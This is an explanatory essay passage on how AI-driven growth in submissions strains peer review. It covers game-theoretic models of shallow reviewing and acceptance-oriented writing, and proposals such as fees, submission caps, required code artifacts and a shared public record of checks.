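In Achim's model, the editor always makes the best available choice. Liu and colleagues instead model authors and reviewers who gradually adopt whichever strategy benefits them most. Authors either write papers to get them accepted or do exploratory research whose reception is less certain. Reviewers either check carefully or rely on surface signs of quality.

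Let x be the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are shallow. The advantage of each practice over its alternative is

writing for acceptance: α + βy

shallow review: γ + κx

In the case that worries Liu and colleagues, α and γ are negative, so neither writing for acceptance nor shallow review is advantageous when the other is absent. But β and κ are positive and large enough that each becomes advantageous once the other is common. Writing for acceptance becomes advantageous when y exceeds −α/β, and shallow review becomes advantageous when x exceeds −γ/κ.

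With α = −0.2, β = 0.5, γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.6, for example, writing for acceptance is the better strategy for authors once more than 0.2/0.5 = 40 percent of reviews are shallow, and shallow review is the better strategy for reviewers once more than 0.3/0.6 = 50 percent of authors write for acceptance. When both shares exceed their thresholds, each practice encourages the other until both take over, and when both shares are below, the practices die out. If only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on the starting point and on which group changes faster.

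Liu and colleagues work through an example that shows how easier paper production affects the first threshold. An acceptance is worth 1 to an author. Careful reviewers accept 45 percent of papers written for acceptance and 65 percent of exploratory ones, and for shallow reviewers the two rates are swapped. Producing a paper written for acceptance reduces the author's payoff by 0.1, and producing an exploratory one reduces it by 0.2.

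If all reviews are careful, writing for acceptance earns 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 per paper and exploration earns 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45. If all are shallow, writing for acceptance earns 0.55 and exploration earns 0.25. Authors prefer writing for acceptance when more than 25 percent of reviews are shallow. If the two kinds of paper required the same resources, the threshold would be 50 percent.

Producing more papers has an even stronger effect. If authors who write for acceptance can submit two papers in the time others take to submit one, they get 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 under careful review, compared with 0.45 for exploration. Even if every reviewer is careful, that is then no longer enough to protect exploratory work.

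Once both bad practices are common, a small reform may not reverse them. In the main example, a venue would have to guarantee careful review for more than 75 percent of papers, or reward careful reviewers enough to outweigh the largest advantage of shallow review. A temporary reward can also work if it lasts until enough people change their behavior. In one simulation it had to last 43 time units, which don't correspond to months or conferences.

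Both stable outcomes in the model have an acceptance rate of 65 percent, so the scientific loss depends on how much the accepted papers are assumed to be worth. If an accepted paper is worth 0.6 when written for acceptance and 1 when exploratory, the bad outcome produces 40 percent less value per submission. If papers written for acceptance were worth 1.2, the bad outcome would produce more value than the other one.

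All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured β or κ at a real conference, so the model can't show how close any conference is to a threshold. If AI makes papers easier to check, or the supply of reviewers grows along with submissions, κ could be zero or even negative. When Liu and colleagues set κ to zero, careful review prevailed from both starting points they tried.

### Fees and submission caps

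Submission fees make it more expensive to submit many weak papers. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6 percent charged a fee, with a median of $143. If reviewers wrongly accept 17 percent of bad papers, someone submitting papers that cost $9 each to produce pays about $53 per acceptance without a fee and about $890 with the median fee. The same fee raises the cost of a $1,120 paper by only 13 percent. The fee would discourage some people from submitting weak papers, but others would pay $890 for a publication that helps them get a job.

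Flat fees also can't restore the signal that Achim's editor has lost. They may deter some submissions, but they charge the same for an ambitious paper as for a modest one. Achim finds that a fee that rises with a paper's scope could separate the two kinds of paper again. Researchers with little funding would have the most trouble paying such a fee.

A more radical option is to let researchers buy reviewers' time at a market price. In Achim's model, cheaper production then increases total benefit, net of costs, because each researcher pays for the checking their work requires. But he warns that paying reviewers by the hour or by the report wouldn't reward careful work.

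In computer science, many venues cap submissions per author instead. ICLR 2027 allows no author to appear on more than 20 submissions. The organizers find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to that many, but they worried that a stricter limit would hurt junior researchers, who can't always control how many papers their supervisors join. Under this limit, 2,000 people could still submit 40,000 single-author papers.

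The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, keep the existing limit of 25 papers per author and add a stricter rule for newcomers. An author may submit only one paper on which none of the authors qualifies as a reviewer. Qualifying generally requires an earlier paper at a recognized venue.

ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) goes further by tying the number of papers reviewed to the number of reviewers. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for conferences on language technology, received about 17,000 in May 2026, 38 percent of them from authors with no available publication record. Since October, authors have had to supply a qualified reviewer or chair for each paper, and papers without one enter a lottery for any remaining places.

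This rule directly addresses the reviewer shortage, but it may shut out good work by newcomers, and a lottery chooses among their papers regardless of quality. ACL Rolling Review plans a mentorship scheme to help people qualify.

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, will limit each author to five submissions in 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that the conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more, without new rules. STOC will also require named authors, public submissions and a video. The organizers worry about authors who use AI to solve a problem they don't understand and then can't answer basic questions about the result.

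A video could restore some of the lost signal if explaining a result is harder to fake than writing it up. An AI system can write the script, though, so live questions would be a better test. Public submissions let reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality, but reviewers may give named authors more or less credit because of their reputations. A developer also couldn't use STOC to get blind reviews of an AI system's papers.

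Submission caps have spread beyond conferences. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) cites AI's effect on tasks such as compiling a literature review and cleaning data. Lemire's *Research paper overload* (2026) reports that arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, caps submissions at two a month.

The preprint server's experience suggests that limiting submissions per author doesn't necessarily limit total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the server received 42,000 new papers in October. That is about 77 percent more than its monthly average in 2025, based on the annual total that Achim gives. Growth might have been faster without the cap, but a cap doesn't stop new authors from each submitting one or two papers.

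In Liu and colleagues' game, a cap on submissions could remove the advantage of submitting two papers for every exploratory one, but only if it were low enough to affect people who write for acceptance. A limit of 20 would still let most of them double their output.

### Required artifacts and shared records

Venues could also require authors to submit their code and logs, as Luo and colleagues propose for autonomous AI research. But the files have to run as well. In the ScientistOne audit, five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs relied on other files that were missing when the auditors reran them. One of The AI Scientist's programs scored 26.26 with a particular computer setting switched on, but 22.34 in the standard rerun.

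A venue could automatically run every submission's code on arrival and return papers that fail to reproduce their main result. At $50 of computing per paper, this would cost about $2 million for the 40,458 rated papers at ICLR 2027. The conference's first round of reviews would be worth about $22.5 million at 3 hours per review and $60 an hour. But reviewers donate their time, while someone would have to pay for the computing. Computing would also cost far more for papers that train large models, and some authors can't share private data.

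Liu and colleagues suggest that venues could also accept a study for publication before anyone knows its results, provided the authors follow their plan. Some journals already do this and call the format Registered Reports. Researchers would find it harder to invent a theory to fit the data, because they would have to state the theory first. However, reviewers would have to look at the work twice, and the format doesn't suit open-ended exploration.

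Much of the checking that researchers already do never reaches other readers. One person may test a key step in a proof while another runs the code, and both keep what they learned in private notes. Zong and Zhang want a shared public record of such checks. Each entry would give the claim and version checked, the depth of the check, the findings, and any conflicts of interest or significant use of AI. Contributors would record their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, so that early opinions would influence later ones less.

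The record would also direct people to the most useful checks. Zong and Zhang suggest ranking possible tasks by

(fit × uncertainty × value × neglect × independence × expected gain) / expected cost

Fit is how well the task suits the person's skills, and independence is lower for people who share a laboratory, model or code with the authors. Suppose the numerator is 20 for the first reproduction of an influential result and 0.5 for a sixth summary of the same paper. If the reproduction takes ten hours and the summary takes one, they score 2 and 0.5 per hour, so the reproduction should come first.

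Someone would still have to estimate how uncertain and valuable each claim is, which is a large part of why assessment is difficult. Zong and Zhang propose pilots to test whether the rankings predict which checks prove useful. Researchers would also need a reason to contribute, so the proposal would make checks citable and give more credit for deeper ones.

A shared record could save a lot of repeated work on papers that many people read, but most AI-written papers that cost little to produce would have few readers or none. Authors could also add large numbers of these papers to the record to make them look more legitimate. Zong and Zhang would therefore make it easy to list a paper but much harder to get an expert's time, and would mark unchecked papers "no qualified evaluation recorded."
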